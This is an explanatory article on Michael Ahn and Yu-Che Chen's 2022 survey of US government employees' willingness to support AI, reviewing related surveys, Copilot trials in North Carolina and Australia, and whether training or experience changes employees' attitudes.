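# Michael Ahn and Yu-Che Chen's Study of Government Employees' Willingness to Use AI

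## What did Ahn and Chen set out to learn, and what is AI-augmented public administration?

*Digital transformation toward AI-augmented public administration* is a survey study that Michael Ahn and Yu-Che Chen published in *Government Information Quarterly* in April 2022. They asked what makes government employees in the United States willing to support the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in government. They found mainly that support depended on how employees perceived the technology, how they expected AI to affect society in the long run, and whether they had already used an AI application. This account is based on the article's abstract, Ahn and Chen's other open publications, and later papers that describe the study.

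Ahn and Chen wanted to explain employees' willingness to support AI, meaning how far an employee favours implementing and using AI in government. This willingness differs from actual use. An employee can favour AI without having access to it, or can want an AI tool removed but use it every day because the employer requires it.

### The authors

Ahn and Chen both came to AI from research on digital government, the study of how public bodies use information technology. Ahn is an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Boston, where he teaches public administration and public policy. UMass Boston's *Michael Ahn* profile lists e-government (public services and information delivered online), smart cities and AI in the public sector among his fields. Chen is a professor at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and directs its School of Public Administration, according to the National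 Academy of Public Administration's *Yu-Che Chen* entry. He studies the governance of AI and digital collaboration between public bodies, and the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Yu-Che Chen, Ph.D* page also lists him as an associate editor of *Government Information Quarterly*, which published the study.

Ahn and Chen had worked together for years before the survey. Ahn's curriculum vitae, in UMass Boston's *Michael J. Ahn*, shows that they presented a conference paper on open and smart government in 2014, edited the *Routledge Handbook of Information Technology in Government* in 2017, and gave a talk on AI and public service in 2018. Much of Ahn's own earlier work was about technology adoption, such as why some American cities took up online communication tools sooner than others.

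### What the terms mean

Digital transformation means using digital technology to change how an organisation works and serves people, not just to put existing forms online. A city that replaces its paper permit application with a web page still follows the old procedure. The work itself changes if the city reorganises the permit office so that software checks each application against the zoning map on arrival and staff spend their day on disputed cases.

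AI-augmented public administration is government in which AI assists public employees or partly takes over their work. *AI-augmented government*, a report by Eggers, Schatsky and Viechnicki from the consultancy Deloitte, describes how Georgia's campaign finance commission processes about 40,000 pages of disclosure forms a month, many of them handwritten. A clerk working alone would read each page and type the donor, date and amount into a database. With AI assistance, handwriting-recognition software would propose the entries and the clerk would check them. The commission chose something close to this, with software reading the forms and crowdsourced reviewers checking the results. With AI alone, the software would read the page and file the record, and nobody would check it unless someone complained.

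Deciding whether a family qualifies for a benefit can take much more judgement than copying a figure. Scholars of public administration call the room for such judgement administrative discretion. Giving software a task that requires discretion is a much bigger step than giving it the typing, even if it is equally accurate at both.

Eggers and colleagues also worked through the options for one government job, the translator:

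- An agency can relieve translators of dull texts and give them harder ones.
- It can split the job up, so that a machine drafts and the translator corrects. Many translators dislike this and think it devalues their skills.
- It can replace the people who translate, say, technical manuals.
- It can augment the translator with software that suggests several versions of a phrase and leaves the choice to the human.

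Ahn and Chen think managers and policymakers determine which of these four things happens, rather than the job or the technology. An employee who hears "AI in government" could be picturing any of them, and would have good reason to feel differently about each.

### An earlier use of the phrase

*7 Ways AI Could Save the Government Money and Boost Productivity* (FedTech, 2017) noted the Deloitte report in May 2017, the month it came out. The phrase "AI-augmented government" was therefore in print five years before Ahn and Chen's article. Ahn and Chen do not credit their own phrase to anyone in the abstract, and it is simple enough that two groups could have come up with it separately.

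The report by Eggers and colleagues is known here mainly for its estimate of how much working time automation could free. They broke federal jobs down into tasks using O*NET, a long-running survey programme that asks workers how much time they spend on each one, and compared the same tasks at two points in time to see how the labour had shifted. They estimated that automation would free 96.7 million federal hours a year, worth $3.3 billion, if investment were low and tasks sped up by 20 per cent. With high investment and a 200 per cent speed-up, the estimate rose to 1.2 billion hours, worth $41.1 billion.

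Set against the 4.3 billion hours that the report gives as the yearly total, the range runs from about 2 per cent of working time to about 28 per cent. The two ends differ because the assumptions differ, so the figures are better read as scenarios than as a forecast. (Deloitte also sells AI services to federal agencies, and advertises them at the front of the report.)

Deloitte used the phrase again in its *Government Trends 2020* series, where it put the potential saving at around 1.3 billion hours and assured readers that AI-augmented government "isn't about replacing humans". Eggers and colleagues had been less reassuring in the 2017 report. They listed replacement as one of four legitimate choices and expected AI to eliminate some jobs, though they thought large losses unlikely in the near term.

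### Why study employees?

Estimates of this kind assume that people will use the tools, and Ahn and Chen started from that assumption. They argue in the abstract of their 2022 article that government employees play a critical role in adopting new technology, and that digital transformation won't be lasting or meaningful unless employees are willing to use it.

Organisational adoption, the formal introduction of AI by an employer, makes a tool available but doesn't ensure that employees will use it. A caseworker who distrusts the tool's fraud scores can ignore them or repeat the whole check by hand, in which case the agency has paid for software and saved no time. The design of the work can also make employees dislike a tool. Eggers and colleagues cite research in which automated systems reduced workers' motivation and satisfaction, and they warn that redesigned jobs may conflict with union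 agreements.

Still, willingness is only one condition among several. A caseworker who trusts the fraud scores too readily will pass on their errors. Bad records are also a problem, however willing employees are. In figures Deloitte published in 2020, 84 per cent of American public-sector executives named data privacy and data quality as the biggest challenges for AI adoption.

Researchers who study technology acceptance have long asked the question Ahn and Chen asked, trying to explain why people adopt some tools and not others. In the usual account, a person forms a belief about whether a tool would help with the job, which researchers call perceived usefulness, and often another about how hard it would be to learn. Those beliefs shape whether the person intends to use the tool. Intention predicts use imperfectly, because people also need access, time and permission. Someone who has used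 a similar tool can better judge the new one's usefulness and is less afraid of learning it, though a bad experience can make them less willing to use it.

Researchers typically test such accounts by asking people in questionnaires how strongly they agree with statements about usefulness, effort and intention, then estimating how closely the answers are correlated. Ahn's curriculum vitae lists a related 2011 article, written with J. Lee and H. Kim, on whether trust in technology and the quality of offline service explain businesses' willingness to adopt e-government services.

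The 2022 study has the same general structure. It includes usefulness, the belief that AI makes work more efficient and effective, and experience, which Ahn and Chen call familiarity and define as an employee's reported past use of some form of AI application. But they also considered beliefs that would not come up in a study of ordinary software, such as whether AI will assist human labour or compete with it, whether it will harm or benefit humanity, and whether it will one day be able to make moral judgements. Classic acceptance research measures whether a person intends to use a tool, whereas Ahn and Chen examined support for AI in government, which is partly an opinion about what one's employer, and the state in general, ought to do.

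### The line of work, and what "AI" meant at the time

The survey grew out of a broader conference paper, *Artificial intelligence in government* (Ahn and Chen, 2020), which placed AI in a series of "frontier technologies" that had already transformed society and the public sector. The paper reviewed how governments were using AI and discussed the challenges it would bring. It won the management paper prize at that year's international conference on digital government research (Digital Government Society, *Dg.o 2020 is proud to announce this year's award winners!*, 2020). Others were interested in the subject too, and one of the poster finalists at the same conference dealt with how employees in public administrations accept new technology. In April 2021 Ahn and Chen gave a talk on administrators' "perceptions, attitudes and misconceptions" about AI, which is close to the theme of the article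 that followed a year later.

In 2020, Ahn and Chen counted four technologies as AI: machine learning (software that finds patterns in data without step-by-step instructions), big data, the Internet of Things (everyday objects and sensors connected to a network), and cloud computing, which few people would now call AI.

The next year, Chen helped to define AI more carefully. In *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance*, Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem (2021) borrowed a definition from the European Commission, which covers systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy towards particular goals. Their list of technologies was still broad, including neural networks, speech recognition, facial recognition, virtual assistants, robots and self-driving vehicles.

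Government AI before 2022 mostly sorted, predicted or looked things up. The 2017 report by Eggers and colleagues gives examples. The US immigration service's virtual assistant, EMMA, received almost half a million questions a month and responded by showing relevant answers. The Las Vegas health district used software to scan Twitter for people who seemed to have food poisoning, then sent inspectors to the restaurants they had visited. In a three-month experiment, those inspections led to citations 15 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for restaurants picked at random.

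In their 2021 review of 26 articles, Zuiderwijk and colleagues found mostly conceptual and exploratory work. They called for more empirical and explanatory studies of the public sector, and for attention to specific forms of AI rather than AI in general. Ahn and Chen's survey helps meet the need for empirical work, but it does less to distinguish forms of AI, since the abstract refers throughout to "AI technologies" as a group and to "some form of AI applications". An employee who had used a help-desk chatbot and one who had used a model for predicting fraud could both count as familiar with AI.

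Ahn and Chen also wrote about how government should control the AI it uses. *Governing AI systems for public values* (2022), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Chen co-edits, appeared online in February 2022, two months before the survey article. It offers design principles and a process for governing AI systems. Public values are usually defined as what people expect government to uphold besides efficiency, such as transparency, accountability and fairness. Ahn and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values* (2023), which combines a literature review with a national survey of US government employees, classifies them more broadly. It includes efficiency, along with privacy, due process and compliance with the law, and lists the replacement of human discretion among the problems that AI raises for governance.

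The chapter and the 2022 article both came out before ChatGPT, so the employees who answered Ahn and Chen's questions can't have had it in mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the week before a workshop on 8 December 2022 (Berkman Klein Center, 2023), roughly eight months after the survey article. It made the public familiar with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. Brookings' *Provisional Principles for the Use of Generative AI* (2024) describes the results as human in quality, quick and cheap. A generative system can draft a reply to a visitor and a memo about it, whereas EMMA could point the visitor to an existing answer.

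In February 2023 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published a commentary by Ahn and Chen (2023), *Building guardrails for ChatGPT*. They expected ChatGPT to benefit nearly everyone in education by summarising material for students, helping teachers with grading, and assisting researchers with literature reviews and translation. They also expected students to paste its text into their essays as their own work, and wrote that schools at every level would have to decide how their academic integrity rules should deal with this.

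## What did the surveys of government employees find?

In the abstract of *Digital transformation toward AI-augmented public administration*, Ahn and Chen link government employees' willingness to support AI to their familiarity with it and their beliefs about how it affects the efficiency and effectiveness of work, whether it will assist workers or compete with them, whether it will benefit or harm humanity, and whether it will eventually be able to make moral judgements. The abstract does not break down the respondents by job or level of government.

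### What each finding means for an employee

Efficiency can improve while effectiveness gets worse. A permit clerk who processes forty applications a day instead of thirty is more efficient, but being more effective would mean that fewer of the permits she approves violate the zoning code. Software that clears applications quickly but misses problems in the difficult ones would make the office more efficient and less effective. The abstract treats the two as a single perception, and employees who thought AI would improve efficiency and effectiveness were more willing to support it.

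Employees who expected AI to become an assistant to human labour rather than a competitor were more supportive of it. A clerk who expects an assistant imagines software drafting letters for her to correct and sign, while one who expects a competitor imagines the letters going out without her. The finding is unsurprising, since supporting a competitor could mean supporting one's own replacement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites it in this sense, alongside research on the threat of job replacement. But the belief is about human labour in general, so a clerk with a strong union contract might feel safe herself and still expect AI to compete with workers elsewhere.

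The question of whether AI will benefit or harm humanity is even less related to office work. An employee might find the agency's handwriting software excellent but oppose AI in government because she fears what AI will do to warfare or elections. Another might put up with a poor chatbot because he thinks AI will cure diseases.

The belief that AI will learn to make moral judgements matters in government because so many decisions there require them. A caseworker deciding whether a family had a good excuse for a late application has to weigh fairness as well as check a date. Ahn and Chen state in the abstract that this belief influenced willingness to use AI, but they don't give the direction. People who hold it might be more willing to trust AI with such judgements, or they might be alarmed because this part of the job had seemed safe from automation.

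Three of the four beliefs are about AI's long-term future and have little to do with the tools employees use. This makes them hard for an agency to change, because a pilot project can't show that AI will turn out well for humanity, even if it shows that software halves the time needed to process a form. Two colleagues could get the same results from the same tool and still disagree about whether government should have it.

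The four beliefs may also reflect one broad attitude rather than four separate reasons. People who like technology in general may give the hopeful answer to each question. The abstract gives no effect sizes that would help separate the beliefs or show which mattered most.

Familiarity is the only factor that Ahn and Chen describe as a strong influence. A "substantial proportion" of their respondents reported having used some form of AI at work, and these employees were more supportive, though the experience may not have caused the support.

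Ahn and Chen concluded from these results that governments should train employees in AI. They expected training to improve employees' understanding and perception of the technology and its potential in government, and so to foster a culture of innovation. They inferred this from the survey, and the abstract reports no test of a training programme. Employees who understand AI better may not view it more favourably. For example, a caseworker who learns how a fraud model works also learns how it fails, and may become less keen to use it.

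### What 323 employees expected

The abstract reports which beliefs were associated with support but not how many employees held them. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values*, which Chen and Ahn published with Yi-Fan Wang in March 2023, is the better source for such numbers. Its tables give the answers of 323 US government employees. Neither article's abstract connects the two surveys, so it is unclear whether anyone answered both.

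Chen, Ahn and Wang asked how much AI would improve four aspects of government. These are the answers, in per cent:

| | No improvement | Modest | Substantial | Transformative | Substantial or transformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.8 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 32.2 | 77.7 |
| Effectiveness | 3.7 | 31.0 | 47.7 | 17.6 | 65.3 |
| Decision making | 7.4 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 22.0 | 61.0 |
| Accountability | 13.3 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 15.8 | 53.9 |

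Nearly a third of respondents expected AI to transform efficiency, but fewer than a fifth expected it to transform effectiveness. Expectations were lowest for accountability, where about one in eight expected no improvement.

However, the scale is flawed because it runs from no improvement to transformative improvement and has no option for employees who think AI will make things worse. Someone who expected accountability to suffer could only choose "no improvement", the same answer as someone who expected no change. The figures are therefore a fair guide to which gains employees thought most likely, but not to how many expected harm.

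Three other questions did ask about drawbacks. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement:

- 51.4 per cent agreed at least slightly that AI in their agency would take away their discretionary authority, and 31.6 per cent disagreed.
- 48.3 per cent agreed that AI would probably harm transparency because of the technical nature of the algorithm, and 30.7 per cent disagreed.
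- 47.4 per cent agreed that the goals set for government AI can't fully take account of societal values beyond technical efficiency, and 31.0 per cent disagreed.

The rest were neutral. Much of the agreement was mild. Only about 30 per cent went beyond "slightly agree" on discretion, and the shares for the other two statements were similar. All three statements describe a loss or a limit, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. The share expecting to lose discretion might have been smaller if the statement had been that AI would leave it intact.

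### Discretion and public values

The question measured whether employees expected to lose discretion, not whether they would mind losing it. A caseworker might welcome the loss if a rule would settle the cases that keep her awake, or if she thinks her colleagues use their discretion unfairly.

They may also have been right only about their own jobs, not about government as a whole. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI changes how discretion is organised more than whether it exists. Software standardises the repetitive steps, while people interpret its results, supervise it and handle exceptions. Suppose an agency introduces a risk score for benefit claims. Discretion over which claims are reviewed closely then moves from the caseworker to the manager who sets the score that triggers a review.

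This can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a decision, since a threshold in software is less visible than a caseworker's signature. It can also change whom an agency serves. In research cited in the same paper, caseworkers reported that predictive scores encouraged them to attend to "easier" clients, which was efficient but worked against the aim of helping those most in need. So the 54 per cent who expected substantially better accountability may have been too hopeful, at least where agencies don't record who set the rules.

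The third statement, on goals, is about public values. Nelson (2026) uses the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman's definition, under which a value is public only if people broadly agree on it. An agency can easily measure progress if it sets its software the goal of closing cases quickly, but due process, which is also on most lists of public values, is much harder to turn into a target.

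In their literature review, Chen, Ahn and Wang sorted the public values affected by AI into three groups. Duty covers responsibility to citizens and compliance with the law. Service covers transparency, effectiveness and efficiency. The social group is the longest and includes accountability, privacy, fairness and equal treatment. They listed sixteen publications each under transparency and accountability, but only two under efficiency. The employees' hopes for AI were nearly the reverse, with efficiency first and accountability last. This is partly because scholars were writing about values that AI might endanger as well as those it might serve, while employees were asked here about improvement.

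### Expecting gains and losses at once

At least 94 of the 323 respondents, or 29 per cent, expected substantial or transformative gains in efficiency and also agreed that AI would take away their discretion. The tables don't show how individuals combined their answers, but 251 respondents expected those gains and 166 agreed that they would lose discretion. These add up to 417, which is 94 more than the number of respondents, so the two groups must overlap by at least that many.

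The overlap is even larger if modest gains count. Only nine respondents expected no improvement in efficiency, so at least 157 of the 166 who expected to lose discretion also expected AI to make government more efficient to some degree.

This fits the 2022 findings, in which support depended on "a series of positive and negative perceptions", so an employee's overall support is hard to infer from any single answer. A caseworker who expects AI to speed up processing but reduce their say over cases has to decide which matters more, and another caseworker with the same expectations could decide differently.

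Other groups have held similarly mixed views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found local policymakers optimistic about AI's effects on innovation, infrastructure and transport, but worried about inequality, job losses and data security. *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025), which reports an experiment with citizens, found that the prospect of efficiency could raise trust, while learning about the problems of governing AI lowered both trust and the feeling of democratic control. If government employees react the same way, their survey answers will depend partly on whether they last heard about AI's benefits or its problems.

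### Who should see the system, and who should take part

Chen, Ahn and Wang also asked about two possible remedies. The first was disclosure. About 75 per cent of respondents agreed at least slightly that government managers should have information on how the algorithms were developed, and 64 per cent agreed that the general public should have it. Eighty per cent favoured giving the managers responsible for a service information about the data its AI system uses, and 64 per cent favoured giving it to the public.

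Employees were thus more cautious about disclosure to the public than to managers, but only 15 per cent opposed disclosing algorithms to the public and 17 per cent opposed disclosing data. Disclosure would only partly address the worry about transparency, though, because the problem described in the statement that 48 per cent accepted was the technical nature of the algorithm. Publishing a model's design helps if the problem is secrecy, but it does little for a benefits applicant who can't understand the design. She would need a reason for the decision in her own case that she can understand and dispute.

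The second remedy was participation. Respondents chose the stage at which public officials should take part in government AI, then did the same for members of the public. The figures are again in per cent:

| Stage | Public officials | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Developing the system | 26.9 | 21.1 |
| Using it in government decisions | 15.5 | 25.7 |
| Assessing the impact of decisions | 7.1 | 14.9 |
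| All of these | 35.9 | 23.8 |

Respondents who chose "all of these" can be counted under every stage. Counted this way, 63 per cent wanted officials involved in development and 45 per cent wanted the public involved. Once a system is in use, the figures were 51 per cent for officials and 50 per cent for the public.

Only 38 per cent of respondents wanted the public involved in setting goals. This is odd, given that 47 per cent doubted that goal setting could take full account of societal values. Goal setting is the stage at which citizens could still ask for more than speed. By the time a system is in use, the agency has chosen its goals and probably signed the contract. Respondents may have thought of goal setting as the job of elected politicians, or may have pictured the public simply as the people affected by the decisions.

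Chen, Ahn and Wang conclude in the abstract that stakeholder participation and collaboration are important solutions. The employees' answers are compatible with this, but they only show when employees would involve the public if it is to be involved. The choices in the table don't include "none of these", so it doesn't show how many employees would rather leave the public out.

### How far the results apply to other employees

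The 2023 abstract calls the survey national, but neither the abstract nor the tables give the method of recruitment. The reference list includes a paper on public administration research conducted through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The respondents could plausibly have come from there, but scholars also cite such papers to explain why they recruited in some other way.

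The sampling method affects who answers. If researchers draw names at random from a list of all government employees, each person has a known chance of selection, and the researchers can calculate how far off the result is likely to be. For 323 people, the margin would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points. Even with a random sample, the 51 per cent who expected to lose discretion could represent 46 to 57 per cent of the workforce, so researchers could not conclude that most government employees expect this. The 78 per cent figure for efficiency would be high enough to indicate a majority despite the margin.

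People recruited through an online marketplace choose to take part, and the researcher usually has to take their word that they work for the government. They are also likely to be more comfortable with computers than government employees such as road crews. Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts far more positive than the American public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. Experts are an extreme case, but a sample that leans even slightly towards people who enjoy technology could overstate how hopeful government employees are, and a margin of error does not account for this.

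Researchers who don't use random sampling can still reduce the problem with quotas and weighting. Quotas set how many people from each group take part, and weighting gives more influence to the answers of under-represented groups. These methods bring a sample closer to the workforce in the characteristics the researchers chose, such as age or occupation, but they can't correct for an interest in AI that nobody measured.

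A skewed sample most distorts percentages like those in the 2023 tables. The 2022 findings are correlations between answers, which can hold even when a sample contains too many enthusiasts. But having few sceptics to compare with the enthusiasts can also weaken those findings. How Ahn and Chen recruited their respondents therefore matters for the 2022 study too, and isn't described in its abstract either.

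Both surveys are also getting old. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reported a multi-country survey in which 74 per cent of public sector workers had used some form of AI at work. In the United Kingdom, the share using generative AI had risen from 22 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent. Nearly all employees will soon answer yes when asked whether they have ever used AI, so the question will be of little use for comparing them.

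## Does using AI make government employees more favourable to it?

Ahn and Chen's advice to train government employees assumes that experience of AI changes people's minds about it. Their 2022 survey can't show this, because respondents answered it only once.

### Three explanations

Employees who had used AI were more supportive of it, and there are at least three possible reasons. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, for instance if it saves them an hour a day. People who already like AI may be more likely to try it. Or a third factor, such as age or type of job, may make people more likely both to use AI and to favour it.

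All three could be true at once, but they lead to different advice. If using AI improves attitudes, training that gets people to use it should raise support. If people who already favour AI take it up sooner, training may teach useful skills without raising support.

An invented example shows how large a gap can arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose an agency has 100 employees. Sixty are enthusiasts, all of whom support AI, and 90 per cent of them use it. The other 40 are sceptics, none of whom support it, but 30 per cent use it anyway, perhaps because a manager insists.

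| | Use AI | Don't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 54 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 12 | 28 |
| All employees | 66 | 34 |
| Share who support AI | 82% | 18% |

Even if training led all 34 non-users to start using AI, support across the agency would still be 60 per cent, because the example assumes that using AI changes nobody's opinion. A manager who saw only the bottom row might train them anyway, having concluded that using AI makes people more favourable to it.

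### What surveys show about users and non-users

The closest parallel to Ahn and Chen's result is in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), a survey of 690 American local officials conducted in October 2020. Horowitz and Kahn scored each official's familiarity with AI from 0 to 3. Each extra point of familiarity was associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving vehicles on a five-point scale, and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery. They controlled for age, sex, education and political party, so those factors are unlikely to explain the link.

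A general liking for technology might explain the link between familiarity and support, though. Officials gained familiarity points for using AI at home or at work, but also for using services such as Netflix or Pandora that recommend films or music. Using Netflix seems unlikely to teach anyone about surgery by machine. Officials who had often used ride-hailing apps such as Uber before the pandemic were also more supportive of self-driving vehicles, although Uber's cars had human drivers. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that these passengers were already used to handing over the driving, but the passengers may also just take up new things early.

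Familiarity mattered for some uses of AI and not for others. Horowitz and Kahn asked about nine more, and familiarity went with approval for five of them:

- planning for natural disasters
- answering emergency calls
- deciding who gets a transplant
- military surveillance
- choosing and promoting local officials

Ahn and Chen found no statistically significant link between using AI and supporting its use for prison sentences, monitoring the population, military force or facial recognition. Their abstract, however, lists facial recognition as a use favoured by officials familiar with AI. Concern about biased algorithms was associated with opposition to all nine uses.

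Employees who have used AI may even worry more about their jobs. Gartner (2021), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 258 government employees in several regions of the world in late 2020. Among those who had worked with AI, 31 per cent saw it as a threat to their jobs, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. But 53 per cent of those with experience also said AI gave them insights that helped them do their job better, compared with 34 per cent of those without.

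The seven-point gap on jobs could easily be chance. Gartner's press release doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but even if they were equal, which would make the comparison about as precise as possible, the margin of error on the difference would be around 11 percentage points. The 19-point gap on insights is less likely to be chance.

A much larger survey found the opposite about job security. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Saba Esnaashari and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. Sixteen per cent of AI users were worried about job security, compared with 23 per cent of non-users. Users were also more optimistic about AI in their field of work, at 75 per cent compared with under 40 per cent of non-users.

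Their figures can also be used to check whether rank explains why users were more optimistic. Supervisors were likelier than other staff to use AI (84 per cent against 68) and to be optimistic about it (73 per cent against 60). If optimism depended only on whether someone was a supervisor, about 66 per cent of users and 63 per cent of non-users would be optimistic, a gap of three points. The actual gap was more than 35 points. Esnaashari and colleagues also report that regressions including demographic characteristics and location supported their comparisons. Age and rank therefore don't seem to account for much of the gap.

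Esnaashari and colleagues say they can't rule out reverse causation, in which people who are already optimistic take up AI. Their figures make this quite plausible. In the United States, 74 per cent of respondents had used AI at work, but only 32 per cent said their organisation had adopted it, so at least 42 per cent had used AI without reporting formal adoption by their employer. Many of them presumably chose to try it, and people who choose to try a tool tend to expect something good from it.

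Employees who have to use AI would make a better test, since they didn't choose to use it. Young (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce*, reports a survey that could have provided one. MissionSquare Research Institute, which studies the American public sector workforce, commissioned the survey of 2,000 state and local government employees, conducted in January 2025. Forty-six per cent used AI tools in their work, and 34 per cent said their employer mandated such tools. Twenty per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI would replace their job function, while 63 per cent were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. But Young doesn't compare the job fears of users and non-users, or of employees who chose to use AI and those who had to.

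Zhikun Liu, who heads the institute, nonetheless used the same survey to argue for training in an article for ICMA, an association of local government managers. Liu wrote that employees who felt "very prepared" for AI had three times the odds of positive morale, and described a virtuous cycle in which training makes people comfortable with AI and comfort leads them to adopt it. This inference is much the same as Ahn and Chen's and has the same weakness, because cheerful employees may be more likely to call themselves prepared. It is also unclear how many employees had any training, because Young's chart gives 38 per cent and the summary of the same report gives 28 per cent.

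### Studies that followed employees through training

A better test is to question the same people before and after they learn to use AI. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) did this in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, a study of the North Carolina Department of Transportation, where Mohamadi Hezaveh works. About 175 employees took a course of one to two hours on generative AI, then spent eight weeks using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. They had live sessions, tutorials and office hours throughout. Of the participants, 81 per cent had rarely or never used Copilot before.

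The study covers the 124 employees who gave usable answers both times. These are their average scores on a five-point scale:

| | Before | After | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | Yes |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | No |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 | No |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | No |

Training and experience lowered these employees' opinion of Copilot's usefulness but did not make them noticeably less willing to use it. The first survey asked whether Copilot *would* improve their work and the second asked about their experience, so the drop mostly reflects disappointed expectations. It varied by task. Far fewer people used Copilot for data and charts than had expected to, while its use for summaries and messages stayed close to what people had expected.

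Participants' worries also changed. Across the paper's two subgroups combined, the share concerned about accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 44 per cent, while the share concerned about jobs and skills rose from 18 per cent to 44 per cent. The second category includes fears of relying too much on AI, losing the habit of critical thinking and losing one's job. This does not fit well with the idea that experience reassures people, though it is closer to Gartner's finding than to the Turing Institute's.

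Shoghli and colleagues also sorted the participants into three groups by their first answers. Of the 35 "skeptics", 40 per cent moved up to the middle group, and of the 19 "champions", 68 per cent moved down. Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, so those with the highest scores the first time tend to score lower the second time, and those with the lowest tend to score higher. This is called regression to the mean. The study had no control group of employees who had neither training nor Copilot, so it can't show how much of the movement was regression to the mean and how much, if any, came from training that made skeptics more favourable and champions less so.

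The Australian Treasury had a similar experience a year earlier. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff who volunteered to use Copilot for 14 weeks in 2024. They all had to complete a training module and score at least 80 per cent on a test. Even so, only 22 per cent of those who answered the final survey had used Copilot at least four or five times a week. Before the trial, staff expected it to help with much of their work. Afterwards, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*, 59 per cent said it had supported no more than a quarter of their weekly workload.

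Some participants gave up on Copilot because it made mistakes or invented information. Others struggled to write instructions for it, which one compared to "trying to learn a new language". Participants commonly asked for more training, tailored to their work. The evaluators thought that disappointed users were less likely to answer the final survey. If so, even these lukewarm results are too favourable. But Copilot was a new product in 2024 and Microsoft was still updating it during the trial, so the disappointment is weak evidence of how staff would react to the better assistants available now.

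Treasury's trial was part of a larger Australian government trial with more than 5,765 licences, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary* describes as non-randomised. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reported that people in the larger trial who did more training also used Copilot more, but this may be because keen employees are likely to do more of both. The before-and-after comparison may also be skewed. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, 1,556 people answered the survey before use and only 831 answered the one after, and those who didn't answer the second may have been the least impressed.

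Assigning people to training at random would solve the problem of keen volunteers. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes such an experiment, with paid participants rather than government employees. One group learned about AI by playing the part of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) being trained, while a control group did a different activity. Afterwards, the first group scored 55.2 on AI literacy and the control group scored 51.4. Trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both activities covered AI's limitations.

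A randomised trial with public officials is now under way in Sri Lanka. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register their experiments in advance, lists the trial's start date as 21 August 2026. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva and colleagues (2026) will give 47 officials access to an AI platform that helps them find research for policy documents, and compare them with 47 who don't get it. The outcomes they measure will include the officials' views on using AI for this purpose.

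The Sri Lankan trial will help show whether using AI changes attitudes, but it will help less in showing whether training does. Another 47 officials will receive training as well as access, but they are volunteers, so the comparison with them won't be random. The trial is also small. Its designers expect to detect differences of about 0.58 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a change the size of the fall in perceived usefulness in North Carolina, which was only about a third of a standard deviation.

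Governments are already training employees without such results. Apolitical (2026), a company that runs courses for public servants, announced in May 2026 that its programme had trained 500,000 of them. Its evidence for the benefits includes a correlation between confidence in AI and use of it, but any of the same three explanations could account for that correlation.

### When reluctance is reasonable

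Training is a poor remedy if employees dislike a tool because it works badly. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, gives many examples of such problems. New York City's chatbot told journalists that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. San Francisco declined to use live AI translation in public meetings because officials thought it made too many mistakes, although nearby cities had adopted it. They may have been too cautious, since San Jose found that the technology made its meetings accessible in more languages and cut costs. But a course on how to use the software wouldn't have addressed their concern about accuracy.

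Shorey also argues that a tool can do its task well and still make the job worse. If a chatbot handles the easy questions, staff spend the day on the hard ones, often with callers already frustrated by the chatbot. If software drafts a translation, somebody has to find the mistakes, which an employee who doesn't speak the language can't do. An employee who has experienced this may well be less favourable to AI than a colleague who has only read about it.

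Shorey accepts that AI could bring real relief from repetitive tasks in short-staffed offices. But the report mostly collects problem cases, so it can't show how common they are. Some of the cases also involve older systems, and a fault in a 2024 chatbot is a weak reason to refuse a much better one today.

Supporters of training can reply that employees need it to tell good uses from bad ones. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. AI raised the quality of their work by 17 per cent on a task that involved understanding documents but lowered it by 12 per cent on a data task, so an employee would have been right to refuse the tool only for the data task. CDDO (2025), the British government's digital office, adds that people who only partly understand AI may try to use it for almost everything,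 or may block it because of the risks. Its interview research suggests that a single good example can sometimes change someone's attitude.

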